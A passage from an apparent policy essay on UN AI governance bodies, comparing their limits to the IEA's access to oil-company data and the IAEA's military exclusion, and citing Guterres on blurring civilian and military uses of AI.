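A more serious difference is who holds the evidence. Several teams in different countries were measuring Antarctic ozone, but a company may hold the only record of what an AI agent did inside its own network. The IEA's founders faced a milder version of this problem, because oil companies held much of the information that governments had lacked in 1973. Their treaty set up an information system that covered confidential company data, which was possible because many of the largest oil companies were subject to the founding countries' laws. The US government could impose a similar system on most of the leading AI developers, but the General Assembly cannot.

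Excluding military AI will also limit the two bodies more than a similar exclusion limited the IAEA. People can usually tell a power station from a bomb, but an army and a hospital may use the same AI model. In November, Guterres told the Security Council that "the line between civilian and military uses of technology is blurring", according to Xinhua. As it blurs further, governments will be able to treat more incidents as military and therefore outside the two bodies' mandates.
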